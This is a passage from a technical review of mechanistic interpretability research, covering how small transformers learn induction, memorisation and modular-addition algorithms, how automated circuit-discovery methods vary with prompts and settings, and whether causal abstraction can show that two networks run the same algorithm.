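Gibson and colleagues traced the circuit behind each behaviour. Both circuits that count pairs begin with attention to the previous state. In the generalising circuit, an induction head in the second layer then averages over all the matches it finds. In the memorising circuit, the first MLP layer encodes each pair, the second attention layer averages these codes over the whole sequence, and the second MLP layer combines the average with the current state. The average works as a label for the chain. When they replaced it with the average from another chain's sequence, the network predicted from that chain's table. On a long sequence from a familiar chain, the two circuits would give almost the same predictions through different intermediate steps.

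All the networks began by predicting from the frequencies of single states. What came next depended on *K*:

- With fewer than about 94 chains, they went on to memorise, at first from single states and gradually from pairs.
- With between 94 and about 7,000 chains, they abruptly formed an induction head and generalised, but later switched to memorising.
- With more than about 7,000 chains, they should keep the induction head however long training lasts.

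The lower threshold depends on how quickly the network learns each circuit. Memorising takes longer when there are more chains, while the induction head takes about the same time to form for any *K*. The circuit that predicts better early on gets more influence over the output, which weakens the training signal for the other. To test this, Gibson and colleagues slowed learning in the induction circuit alone, and the threshold roughly doubled. When they sped up memorising by feeding the chain's identity to the second MLP layer, the threshold rose about tenfold. Close to the threshold, the outcome depends on the seed. Of 64 networks trained on the same 94 chains, some formed an induction head early and others had none after 50,000 steps.

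The upper threshold is less certain, because no finite training run can prove that a network will never memorise. Gibson and colleagues extrapolated from the delay before memorising begins, which grows steeply as *K* approaches 7,000. A second extrapolation, from the share of chains that networks memorised, gave about 5,000. The limit seems to reflect capacity, since removing one hidden layer from the second MLP in a simplified model of the memorising circuit cut the number of chains the model could handle by a factor of ten.

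These thresholds are empirical, and the paper's mathematical theory covers only the abrupt change from counting single states to counting pairs, in a transformer reduced to eight weights and a set of position terms. It explains that training reliably moves towards an induction head because small statistical biases in the sequences favour attending to the previous state and matching on it, even before either is of much use.

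Gibson and colleagues forced the second attention layer to attend evenly to all positions, which rules out an induction head. Transformers with vectors of about 100 numbers still showed all four behaviours. A vector of that size can hold all 100 probabilities in a chain's table, so the averaging circuit can also generalise. Two networks can therefore behave alike, counting pairs and handling new chains, even though only one has an induction head.

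### An algorithm that appears and then fades

If a network generalises first and memorises later, the algorithm it ends up with depends on when training stops. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) followed such a change inside a two-layer transformer without MLPs.

The network saw two images of handwritten characters, each followed by its label, and then a third image to label. There were 12,800 classes of character, each with a permanent label, and one of the two labelled images always belonged to the same class as the third. The network could solve this in two ways:

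1. In-context learning: find the matching image and copy the label next to it.
2. Context-constrained in-weights learning: recall from training which label belongs to the third image, find that label in the sequence and copy it.

Swapping the two labels in a test sequence distinguishes the strategies, because in-context learning then gives the swapped label and the other strategy gives the label from training. In-context learning dominated early. Both strategies were present from about 3 million to 20 million training sequences, after which the other strategy completely replaced in-context learning. A third strategy, recalling labels without looking for them in the sequence, barely developed.

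The attention heads in the second layer hardly changed during the switch. They worked as induction heads at first and went on copying labels afterwards. The change was in the first layer, whose heads stopped attending to the previous token and attended to their own position instead. Singh and colleagues showed this by combining weights from different points in training. When they gave earlier versions of the network the final second layer, those versions behaved almost as they had before, except at the very start of training. When they froze the first layer at some point, the network's behaviour stopped changing too. Someone who compared only the second-layer heads at the two stages would find the same components taking part in two different algorithms.

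The shared layer also explains why in-context learning appears at all. When Singh and colleagues changed the labels from sequence to sequence, so that only in-context learning could work, the network got stuck for a long time. It learned quickly once they gave it the second layer from a network that had finished ordinary training. The slower strategy thus helps to form a layer that the faster strategy depends on, and later replaces the faster strategy. The researchers call this mixture of cooperation and competition "coopetition".

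The researchers reproduced the rise and fall of in-context learning in a small mathematical model with four vectors, two of them shared between the strategies. This suggested that in-context learning would last if it were as accurate in the long run as the competing strategy. It was less accurate because the matching image was usually a different drawing of the same character. When the researchers used the identical drawing, in-context learning persisted, and it showed no sign of fading in a 12-layer transformer either. The mathematical model is an analogy and was not derived from the transformer's equations, but it predicted the result of this new experiment.

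### What depth makes affordable

Architecture can also favour one algorithm over another, as the attention rate did with the Clock and the Pizza and the convolution did with recall in Mamba. It can even rule out an algorithm by making it need an unrealistically large network. *Sequential Group Composition* (Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) calculates the size needed when a network receives *k* group elements at once and has to give their product.

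Because addition is associative, the same sum can be computed in several ways. To add 8, 6, 5 and 9 on a 12-hour clock, one can keep a running total (8 + 6 = 2, 2 + 5 = 7, 7 + 9 = 4) or add pairs in parallel (8 + 6 = 2 and 5 + 9 = 2) and then combine the results (2 + 2 = 4). A network with a single hidden layer can do neither, because it has nowhere to store an intermediate result and so has to combine all the inputs at once.

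That requires products with one factor from every input, while a neuron can only add its inputs and apply a function to the sum. In the network that Marchetti and colleagues study, the function raises the sum to the power *k*. For three numbers, four such neurons can produce the product:

*xyz* = [(*x* + *y* + *z*)³ − (*x* + *y* − *z*)³ − (*x* − *y* + *z*)³ − (−*x* + *y* + *z*)³] / 24

With 1, 2 and 3, this gives (216 − 0 − 8 − 64)/24 = 6. Each additional input doubles the number of sign combinations. Marchetti and colleagues prove that this exponential growth is unavoidable in general. For addition modulo *p*, their construction uses (*k* + 1)2^(*k*−1) neurons for each of the *p*/2 frequencies (rounded down). The widths at which 2,205 training runs succeeded were consistent with this formula.

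A recurrent network can keep the running total and reuse the same neurons at every step. A deep network can combine pairs in parallel, which halves the number of elements in each layer. On the 12-hour clock, the constructions have these sizes:

| Elements | One hidden layer: neurons | Recurrent: neurons | Recurrent: steps | Deep: neurons in widest layer | Deep: hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
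| 4 | 240 | 36 | 3 | 72 | 2 |
| 8 | 6,912 | 36 | 7 | 144 | 3 |
| 16 | 3,342,336 | 36 | 15 | 288 | 4 |

The three designs compute different intermediate quantities, so they implement different algorithms even though each uses the same irreducible representations. But Marchetti and colleagues built the recurrent and deep solutions by hand and do not prove that training finds them. They offer partial evidence for recurrent networks, whose trained weights mostly kept the representations separate from one step to the next, as in the hand-built version. Depth makes a more efficient algorithm possible but does not guarantee that training will use it. Some of the transformers that Li, Guo and Andreas trained to track permutations did seem to combine neighbouring results in parallel, but others with the same architecture worked out parity separately.

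The paper does analyse training for the network with one hidden layer, in the limit where the starting weights are close to zero. Under further simplifying assumptions, the network learns one representation at a time. If every group element has its own input symbol, the network learns representations with smaller matrices first, and longer sequences strengthen this preference. In S₅, the score that determines the order favours a 4 × 4 representation over the 6 × 6 one by a factor of 1.2 for sequences of two elements and 2.25 for sequences of five. The weak preference at length two may be why Chughtai and colleagues found only a loose tendency towards small representations. The order also depends on the data, since other input encodings can change it.

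### Why modular-addition networks use waves

Even with the data and architecture fixed, a network can fit a complete addition table in many ways, some of which don't involve circles. Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023) show in *Feature emergence via margin maximization* that a penalty on large weights can select the solutions made of waves.

The argument uses the margin, which is the logit of the right answer minus the highest wrong logit, on the input where this difference is smallest. Doubling all the weights would increase the margin without improving the method, so the comparison holds the total size of the weights fixed. An earlier theorem shows that as the penalty used in training shrinks towards zero, the network with the lowest penalised loss approaches the largest possible margin.

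The network in the proof has one hidden layer and squares its inputs. For inputs *a* and *b*, a neuron adds

(*u*(*a*) + *v*(*b*))² × *w*(*c*)

to the logit for *c*. The derivation goes roughly as follows:

1. Expand the square. Only the term 2*u*(*a*)*v*(*b*) affects how far the right answer leads on average, because the other terms depend on a single input.
2. Split *u*, *v* and *w* into waves. The average lead becomes a sum over frequencies, and each frequency contributes the product of its strengths in the three sets of weights.
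3. Hold the sum of the squared strengths fixed. If all three sets use one frequency with strength 1, the product is 1. If they divide the same total evenly between two frequencies, each strength is 0.71, each product is 0.35, and the sum is only 0.71. The best neuron therefore uses a single frequency.
4. Combine neurons so that every wrong answer trails by the same amount. This takes every frequency. With *p* = 5 and only frequency 1, wrong answers score 0.31 or −0.81. Adding frequency 2 gives all of them −0.5.

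Under the theorem, every network with the maximum margin has these properties if it has at least 4(*p* − 1) neurons. The theorem also requires the complete addition table and a penalty that adds up the cubes of the neurons' sizes instead of the usual squares. Networks trained under these conditions with *p* = 71 matched the prediction almost exactly. ReLU networks with an ordinary penalty came close to it, with the strongest frequency typically holding about 90 percent of a neuron's input weights, measured by squared size.

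The transformer that Nanda and colleagues analysed used five of 56 frequencies, contrary to the prediction that every frequency appears. The embedding table may be the reason, since the networks in the theorem have none, and McCracken and colleagues found that adding one sharply reduces the number of frequencies. Width can't explain the difference, because the theorem requires 448 neurons and the transformer had 512.

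Width probably matters for other groups. Morwani and colleagues prove a similar result for several groups: each neuron uses one representation, and every representation except the trivial one appears. For S₅ the theorem requires at least 1,190 neurons, but the networks in which Chughtai and colleagues usually found only two representations had 128.

The theorem also doesn't fix which neuron gets which frequency, and its only constraint on the phases is that a neuron's output phase must equal the sum of its two input phases. The input phases can therefore be equal, as in the Pizza's disc, or unequal, as in the torus. But a network made up entirely of equal-phase neurons could not reach the maximum margin. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* studies a network that uses the same weights for both inputs, which makes the phases equal, and finds false peaks in the logits at 2*a*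 and 2*b*. Because of these peaks, the wrong answers no longer all trail the correct one by the same amount. In the theorem's simplified setting, maximising the margin therefore favours a torus wherever the architecture permits one. This agrees with what Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found in networks that receive their inputs side by side.

A theorem about the best network does not show that training reaches it. Accuracy alone does little to determine which frequencies a network uses. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that a ReLU network with random phases almost certainly adds any given pair correctly if it is wide enough, whichever non-zero frequencies its neurons have. *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (Memana, 2026) proves that a single neuron need not settle on one frequency either. It considers one ReLU neuron trained without weight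 decay, starting from weights that make it respond to only one pair of inputs. Training can reduce this response to zero, after which the neuron never changes again and its weights remain spread over all frequencies. Random starting weights lead to this outcome with a probability above zero. This doesn't contradict the theorem of Morwani and colleagues, which concerns wide networks with a penalty.

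Measurements of a larger network suggest that weight decay helps each neuron settle on a single frequency. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* tracks a ReLU network with 512 neurons and *p* = 23, trained on three quarters of the addition table under strong weight decay. The network first memorises its examples, with several frequencies growing in each neuron. Weight decay then removes the weaker frequencies while the strongest keeps growing, and the error on unseen pairs drops sharply. After about 10,000 steps, weight decay becomes the main influence and slowly raises accuracy on those pairs to nearly 100 percent.

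## How much do circuits differ because of the way they are found?

Two circuits can look different even when they come from the same network. Researchers now find most circuits in language models with automated searches, and the result depends on the prompts, the search method and its settings. Anyone comparing models therefore has to separate differences between the networks from differences between the searches.

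### Scoring a connection

An automated search treats the model as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and MLP layers. An edge runs from each node to every later node that can read its output from the residual stream. Pythia-160M has 11,467 edges and Pythia-410M has 80,581. The search needs pairs of prompts and a metric, such as the logit gap between two names. Each pair has a clean prompt, on which the model shows the behaviour, and a corrupted prompt, which changes the detail that matters, such as which name occurs twice.

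An interchange intervention tests an edge directly by replacing the value the edge carries on the clean prompt with the value it carries on the corrupted prompt. ACDC (Automated Circuit Discovery) tests edges one at a time this way and deletes each edge whose replacement changes the output by less than a threshold. This is slow because every test requires another run of the model.

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, introduced edge attribution patching, which estimates all these interventions at once. The score of an edge is

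(*e*_corrupted − *e*_clean) · ∂*L*/∂*e*

where *e* is the activation the edge carries and *L* is the metric. The derivative, taken on the clean prompt, is the rate at which the metric changes with the activation. One run on each prompt supplies the activations, and one backward pass, the calculation that training uses to adjust weights, supplies the derivatives for every edge. The method then keeps the edges with the largest scores, whatever their sign.

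The estimate is exact only if the metric changes at a constant rate. Suppose *L* = ReLU(*e* − 1), with *e* = 0 on the clean prompt and *e* = 3 on the corrupted one. The real intervention changes *L* by 2, but the derivative at *e* = 0 is 0, so the edge's score is 0. A later version, EAP-IG, averages the derivative over several points between the two prompts. With points at 3, 2.4, 1.8, 1.2 and 0.6, the average is 0.8 and the score is 0.8 × 3 = 2.4, which is much closer to 2.

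Syed and colleagues found that edge attribution patching scores explained only 27 percent of the variance in the effects of real interventions in a small model that completes Python documentation. Even so, the method's circuits matched those researchers had found by hand better than ACDC's did on two of three tasks.

### Settings that change the graph

The threshold largely determines the size of the circuit. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) raised or lowered ACDC's threshold by a factor of 2.5, and the circuits became two to three times smaller or larger.

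The choice of metric also matters, and not every method can use every metric. Edge attribution patching, unlike ACDC, can't use the KL divergence, which measures how far one set of predicted probabilities is from another. The divergence is at its minimum in the unaltered model, so its derivative there is zero for every edge. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, list six choices that define an ablation, including what replaces the original activation and at which tokens. No two of the published studies they compare used the same combination.

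Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much circuits in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B vary with the prompts used to find them. They drew 100 new samples from the same set of prompts, with repeats allowed, and used each sample to search for a circuit. They measured overlap with the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The average overlap across models and tasks was 0.56. Paraphrasing the prompts changed the circuits less, with an overlap of 0.80.

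Changing the settings could have a much larger effect. On the task of completing a date range with a later year, two versions of EAP-IG found circuits of 10 and 28 edges in the instruction-tuned Llama model. The circuits shared only three edges, an overlap of 0.086. Each circuit disagreed with the full model's top prediction on about 20 percent of inputs, so neither is preferable on accuracy.

Approximation accounts for only part of the variation in edge scores between prompts. When Méloux and colleagues performed the exact interventions in GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of a typical edge's effect was still about half its mean. With edge attribution patching, which approximates those interventions, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

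Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, made circuits more stable across samples with a scoring rule that follows each activation more closely as the prompt changes, but the rule did not remove the effect of sentence templates. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the circuits for single prompts fell into two groups by template, with substantial overlap within each group and almost none between them. Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase the prompts for this task, which may be one reason they found a weaker effect of wording.

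In *Beyond Patching*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) avoid corrupted prompts by looking for patterns in the derivatives that paraphrases share. The user no longer has to make an arbitrary choice of corrupted prompt, but still has to choose the paraphrases and how many components to keep.

Wu, Tonin and Cevher conclude that the model uses different circuits for different templates. They may be right, but low overlap between the circuits is not enough to establish this. It also requires testing whether a circuit found with one kind of prompt works on another.

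### Seventy-five circuits for one copying task

Bayat Makou and colleagues ran this test on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each sequence contained five random words, a target word, ten distracting words and the first five words again. The model had to predict the target, which an induction head can do.

They kept the task fixed and varied only how common the words were in Pythia's training text. There were four frequency bands, matched for word length, and a control condition that mixed them. For each model and condition they drew three separate sets of words and ran ACDC on each, which gave 75 circuits. The table compares circuits from the same band with circuits from different bands, and gives the accuracy of the isolated circuits on their own band and on the others:

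| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Accuracy, own band | Accuracy, other bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 42% | 39% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 92% | 90% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 96% | 95% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 93% | 90% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 88% | 86% |

Most of the variation appears between circuits found from different sets of words in the same band. At an overlap of 0.385, two 100-edge circuits share only about 56 edges. Changing the band lowered the overlap only slightly further. Circuits found from one set of words still worked almost as well on another set from the same band.

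The edges found in all five conditions could not match the full circuit's accuracy by themselves. In Pythia-1.4B they retained only 14 percent of it. Adding the edges found in three or four conditions closed at least 99 percent of the remaining gap in every model above 70M parameters. The edges common to all conditions also included most of the heads that show the usual induction pattern, and all 25 such heads in Pythia-1.4B. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the model has redundant routes for the same computation, and that small differences in the data determine which routes ACDC keeps.

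They also report that edges specific to one band helped the other bands 81 to 97 percent as much as they helped their own band. This figure is hard to interpret because the edges tested seem to include some that several bands share, since the gain on a circuit's own band equals the whole gap between the common edges and the full circuit. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from the two rarer bands were 92.1 percent accurate on common words, but circuits from the two more common bands were only 71.7 percent accurate on rare words. The researchers attribute this difference to the circuits for rare words being larger.

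A transfer test is informative only if it can fail, so one check used small transformers trained on a task with two rules. The first token determined whether the model should copy from the prompt or recall a memorised answer. In six of these models, separate ablations confirmed that the two rules depended on different components. Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 0.79 and circuits for different rules by 0.21, and the edges found for one rule did not help with the other. The method can therefore detect different mechanisms, at least when they are this distinct.

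The interchange interventions are weaker evidence. Copying the residual stream at the last token from one band's sequence to another's made the larger models give the first sequence's answer at least 94 percent of the time. But the interventions worked best in late layers, where the activation may already contain the answer, so two different algorithms could both produce this result.

The result also depends on how finely the circuit is tested. The accuracy of the common core rises by 22 to 85 percentage points if the test keeps every outgoing connection of a selected component instead of only the selected edges. Studies that compare whole attention heads can therefore make an incomplete circuit look nearly complete.

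### Overlap between unrelated tasks

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) examined the opposite problem, in which circuits look alike without sharing an algorithm. They studied five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters on six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, IOI, a multiple-choice question about colours, and easy and hard science questions. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they selected the top 10 percent of components by EAP-IG score. They defined the task's circuit as the components selected for at least half of the prompts.

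Within a task, the same attention heads and MLP layers recurred reliably across prompts. The task's circuit covered a median of 88.6 percent of the circuit for a single prompt, but 3.9 percent when the analysis was repeated with individual MLP neurons.

But the recurring components were much the same for every task. Circuits for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56, and removing a task's own circuit lowered its accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. For neuron circuits the difference was 29.4 points, so they were specific to their task, although they varied from prompt to prompt. A second search method, relevance patching, gave the same broad contrast. However, changing the method altered the circuit more than changing the task did. The relevance patching and EAP-IG circuits for the same task had an overlap of only 0.23.

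Circuits for different tasks overlap partly because they draw on the same small set of MLP layers. Gemma 2 2B has 234 components, so the top 10 percent is 23 components. In the two Gemma models, MLP layers made up 93.5 and 98.5 percent of the task circuits, and Gemma 2 2B has only 26 such layers. Two sets of about 23 components drawn almost entirely from the same 26 layers have to overlap heavily, whatever the tasks are.

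Components that every task needs are weak evidence of which algorithm a network uses for any one task. The two programs for checking a permutation both compare numbers, and disabling comparison would break both, although one sorts the list and the other looks for duplicates. Similarly, a circuit for IOI and a circuit for addition can share MLP layers that prepare the tokens for almost any later computation. Overlap is stronger evidence of a shared algorithm if the shared components matter much less for unrelated tasks.

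Li and Subramani raise this objection to earlier work on shared circuits, including Merullo and colleagues' comparison of IOI and the coloured-objects task. Merullo and colleagues had more evidence than overlap, because their intervention on GPT-2 medium's attention heads corrected the model's mistakes in the way the proposed algorithm predicted.

Some circuits have components specific to one task. Removing the components that belonged to the addition circuit but not to another task's circuit cut accuracy by 95 percent on addition and by 25 percent on the other tasks. None of the other five tasks had a set of components so clearly specific to it.

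### Ordinary inputs that a circuit misses

A circuit can also be stable but leave out something the model does. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) tested the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small on a million combinations of clean and corrupted prompts, looking for the cases where it differed most from the full model. It measured the difference with the KL divergence, which is 0 when two sets of predictions are identical. The mean was 5.15 and the maximum 14.64. For a circuit that completes date ranges, the mean was 2.09 and the maximum 5.31.

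The sentences on which the circuit did worst were ordinary, and many involved a romantic object, such as a kiss or a necklace. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suspect that components outside the circuit become active in such contexts, but they did not trace those components.

The result is compatible with the high faithfulness score that Wang and colleagues reported for the same circuit. That score is an average and covers only the logit gap between the two names, while the KL divergence covers every possible next token. The new test also paired sentences with different objects and places, so activations from outside the circuit could carry information about the wrong object. This may partly explain the high mean KL divergence.

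Extreme scores on single prompts can also come from how faithfulness is calculated. It divides the circuit's effect by the full model's effect, so it can become very large when the model's effect is close to zero. Wu, Tonin and Cevher found that these small model effects explain most of the extreme values in their experiments. The KL divergence doesn't divide by the model's effect, so the failures on romantic sentences need another explanation. Two models with matching IOI circuits may still handle these sentences differently.

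### A baseline for comparing models

A difference between two models' circuits is meaningful only if it exceeds the variation between repeated searches of one model. Suppose that circuits from two checkpoints of the same training run overlap by 0.40. If repeated searches of a single checkpoint also overlap by about 0.40, as they did in Pythia-1.4B, the comparison gives no evidence that the circuit has changed. If repeated searches overlap by 0.80, as in Pythia-70M, the circuit probably has changed. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap is at least 0.8 over at least 100 resamples.

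Edges in separately trained models don't correspond directly in this way, because heads with the same role can be in different places. Researchers then have to compare what the heads do, how many there are or what happens when they are removed. These measurements also need a baseline, which should cover the metric as well as the prompts. In Xu's comparison, OLMoE's S-inhibition heads seemed unimportant for IOI when judged by accuracy but important when judged by the logit gap, so the choice of metric alone could make OLMoE look different from Pythia or similar to it.

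Two models' circuits must differ by more than the baseline to show that the models use different algorithms, but that difference alone is not enough. In all five Pythia models, circuits from different frequency bands overlapped less than circuits from the same band, a statistically reliable difference. Yet on average, the circuits worked nearly as well on inputs from other bands as on inputs from their own.

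## What test could show that two networks run the same algorithm?

Causal abstraction is the best-developed candidate for a test of whether two networks run the same algorithm. It is a formal relation under which interventions on a network match interventions on a simpler algorithm. Neither the networks' outputs nor the overlap between their circuits can settle the question. The disputes over the Clock and the Pizza and over group multiplication lasted partly because researchers had no agreed test.

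### One algorithm for two networks

*Causal Abstraction* treats both the network and the algorithm as causal models. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that computes its value from other variables. An intervention overrides a variable's rule and fixes its value. A network's variables are its activations, and it may have millions of them, while an algorithm may have only three or four.

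For example, the intermediate variables in the school method for adding two-digit numbers are the last digit of the answer, the sum of the tens digits, and a carry, which is 1 if the ones digits add up to more than 9 and 0 otherwise. For 27 + 64, the last digit is 1, the tens digits add up to 8 and the carry is 1, so the answer is 91. For 18 + 11, the carry is 0. If we replace the carry in the first sum with the carry from the second, the algorithm's answer changes from 91 to 81.

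To test whether a network adds this way, a researcher proposes a map from activations to variables, for instance that certain neurons hold the carry. The researcher then copies the activations of those neurons from a run on 18 + 11 into a run on 27 + 64. If the neurons hold the carry, the network should answer 81. If they hold the whole sum of the ones digits, it should answer 89, and if they hold the final answer, it should answer 29. The algorithm abstracts the network if both give the same answer after every such swap. In practice, researchers sample the swaps and report the share with matching answers, called the interchange intervention accuracy.

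A network may spread one variable over many neurons, so distributed alignment search, a method from Geiger and colleagues, uses an invertible map to rewrite a layer's activations in new coordinates. It then swaps one or more of these coordinates between two runs and converts the result back. Training adjusts the map so that the network's answers match the algorithm's as often as possible.

A natural test, based on causal abstraction, is whether a single algorithm abstracts both networks. That algorithm has to be detailed enough to distinguish between methods. For addition, a description that only pairs each input with its answer, with no intermediate variables, abstracts every network that adds correctly. Sun and Toneva prove that if researchers can choose any level of detail, all networks with the same outputs count as equivalent, so a useful test has to fix the intermediate variables first.

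### Many algorithms for one network

Even with intermediate variables, several algorithms can fit the same network. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* with a network small enough to search exhaustively. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1.

There are several ways to build XOR from simpler logical operations. One method computes "A or B" and "A and B", and outputs 1 if the first is true and the second is false. Another computes "A but not B" and "B but not A", and outputs 1 if either is true. When both inputs are 1, the first method's intermediate values are both 1 and the second's are both 0, but both methods output 0.

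Méloux and colleagues first listed every possible circuit in the network and kept the 85 that computed XOR perfectly by themselves. These circuits had more than 45,000 consistent interpretations of their neurons as logical operations, an average of 535.8 per circuit. They then started from two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that passed every interchange intervention. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, and there were 159 ways to place them in the network.

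The totals exaggerate the problem for comparing algorithms, because Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in different neurons as a separate explanation. Between two networks, that would only be a difference in layout. The bigger problem is that two different algorithms fitted the same network. If one network fits both XOR methods and another fits only the first, they pass the natural test only if the researcher happens to try the first method.

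XOR is also an unusually easy task to fit. Ignoring the researchers' added noise, it has four inputs, so there are only 16 ordered pairs to swap between. Two-digit addition has 8,100 sums and more than 65 million pairs, so a wrong algorithm has many more chances to fail.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started from algorithms. Training a network on up to four logical operations at once reduced the number. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. That experiment did not test algorithms, so it doesn't show that several algorithms would fit the network.

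Méloux and colleagues consider whether an explanation needs to be unique. Several explanations may work equally well for predicting or controlling a network. But choosing the simplest candidate isn't enough to find the one correct algorithm, because simplicity did not single out one explanation in their experiments. They suggest a stricter use of causal abstraction, in which the algorithm has to account for all of the network's states and researchers have to justify leaving out any component.

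### Maps that can fit anything

The choice of map between network and algorithm is a separate difficulty. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the map can be as complicated as we like, any algorithm for a task abstracts any network under five assumptions:

1. The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text.
2. Different inputs produce different activations in every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
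3. In every layer, there is some activation that leads to each possible output.
4. The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.
5. The network solves the task.

The first three assumptions allow the map to work like an enormous lookup table. From an activation, it can identify the input and compute the value the algorithm's variable would have. After the swap, it can return an activation that leads to whatever answer the algorithm predicts. The map then carries out the algorithm, and the network only has to preserve the input and produce each answer from some activation.

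Sutter and colleagues found such maps in practice. They tested whether Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters implement an algorithm for IOI with one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is named first or second. Swapping this variable should switch the answer to the other name. With non-linear maps, interchange intervention accuracy was 100 percent in untrained models of every size. These models had random weights and could not do the task, so the result goes beyond the theorem, which assumes that the model can do the task.

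One reply is to allow only linear maps, which can rotate and stretch the coordinates but cannot look up individual inputs. In the 410-million-parameter model, the accuracy of linear maps rose during training roughly as the model's performance did, and came close to perfect only at the end. A test of what the model has learned should behave this way. But the restriction assumes that networks store information linearly, so a linear map could miss a variable stored another way. Sutter and colleagues lean towards the linear assumption for this task but say they cannot justify it formally.

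Another reply is to test the map on inputs unlike those used to fit it. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that it will work on new inputs. The non-linear map failed when the training and test sentences had no names in common. New sentences alone are not a strict enough test, since the maps did generalise to unseen sentences with familiar names.

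### Spurious pathways

Linear maps can also mislead. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) explains why with a rule that English doesn't have, under which a subject's gender determines whether its verb is singular or plural. "The man next to the counter" would take "is", and "The woman next to the counter" would take "are".

Take a language model that follows normal English and add one neuron that records gender but has no outgoing connections. The model's behaviour cannot change. Now suppose that the neuron is −3 for "man" and 3 for "woman", and that a number direction, which is −1 for both sentences, produces a plural verb whenever it is positive. A linear map can combine the two values into their sum and their difference:

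| | Number | Gender | Sum | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Man" sentence | −1 | −3 | −4 | 2 |
| "Woman" sentence | −1 | 3 | 2 | −4 |
| "Man" sentence with the sum from "woman" | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Swapping only the sum changes the number value from −1 to 2, so the model predicts "are". The gender neuron has no effect on anything in the model, but the experiment makes gender appear to control the verb. Sutter, Yao and colleagues call the combined coordinate a parasite feature.

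An invertible linear map can provably create such a feature whenever one direction separates the inputs into two groups and another controls the output, provided that the groups are compact and far enough apart. The two directions can be unrelated. A similar theorem with stricter conditions applies to pure rotations.

The experiments used a rotation of the activations, followed by a further linear map on just two of the resulting coordinates. In Pythia-1B, this was enough to make the subject's gender control the verb. That result is harmless, because nobody would propose that rule for English. The result for the carry in two-digit addition is more worrying, because an interpretability benchmark had treated the carry as a variable that a model might plausibly use. In Llama 3.1 8B, rotations alone could not locate a carry, but with the slightly more flexible map, two coordinates controlled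 the tens digit as the school method predicts.

Two checks suggested that this carry was spurious. Removing the two coordinates lowered the model's accuracy on sums only from 99.1 to 98.8 percent, so the model may hardly have relied on them, although other components could have compensated for the loss. The team also moved activations to points throughout the plane defined by the two coordinates. Sums with and without a carry were separated along one diagonal, but the answer changed along the other. In a genuine case, where the verb depends on whether the subject is singular or plural, each unaltered activation already lay in the region that produces its own output.

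Researchers still disagree about when such a pathway counts as an illusion. Makelov and colleagues earlier described a special case, in which the direction that separates the inputs has no effect on the output. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied that an intervention can pass through such directions and still reflect a real mechanism. Parasite features are a broader class, because the separating direction may hold information that the model uses for something else. Sutter, Yao and colleagues argue that combining two causally unrelated directions misrepresents the model either way, but they admit that "causally unrelated" is hard to define precisely.

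### Comparing families of implementations

All these problems arise when a researcher proposes an algorithm and looks for it in a network. Sun and Toneva try to compare two networks without naming an algorithm at all. Their principle is that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Nobody can list all these networks, so they estimate the overlap with a score called congruity:

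1. Make a variant of each network by changing components that don't matter for the task. The variant should still run the same algorithm.
2. Check whether the first network's activations are closer to those of its own variant than to those of the second network. Count 1 if they are and 0 if not.
3. Do the same starting from the second network, and add the two counts.
4. Repeat with new variants and calculate the average total, *m*, which lies between 0 and 2. The score is 1 − |*m* − 1|.

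If the networks share an algorithm, each should be closer to its own variant only about half the time, so *m* and the score are both about 1. If they don't, each should nearly always be closer to its own variant, so *m* is near 2 and the score near 0. For example, if the first network is closer to its own variant in seven of ten rounds and the second in six, *m* is 0.7 + 0.6 = 1.3 and the score is 2 − 1.3 = 0.7.

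Distance here means how badly the best linear map converts one network's activations into the other's, taking the worse of the two directions.

To calibrate the score, Sun and Toneva wrote six programs that check whether a list of ten numbers is a permutation, and turned each into a transformer. Four of the programs sort the list first. One of these then checks that neighbours all differ by the same amount, and another checks that odd and even numbers alternate. The two remaining programs don't sort. One replaces each number with the count of smaller numbers in the list and looks for repeats, so 1, 2, 2 becomes 0, 1, 1 and fails.

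They then made 100 variants of each program, with two to six layers and vectors of 32 to 2,048 numbers. Each variant was a new network trained to respond to interventions in the same way as the original program, so the researchers knew which networks shared an algorithm, at least as causal abstraction defines it.

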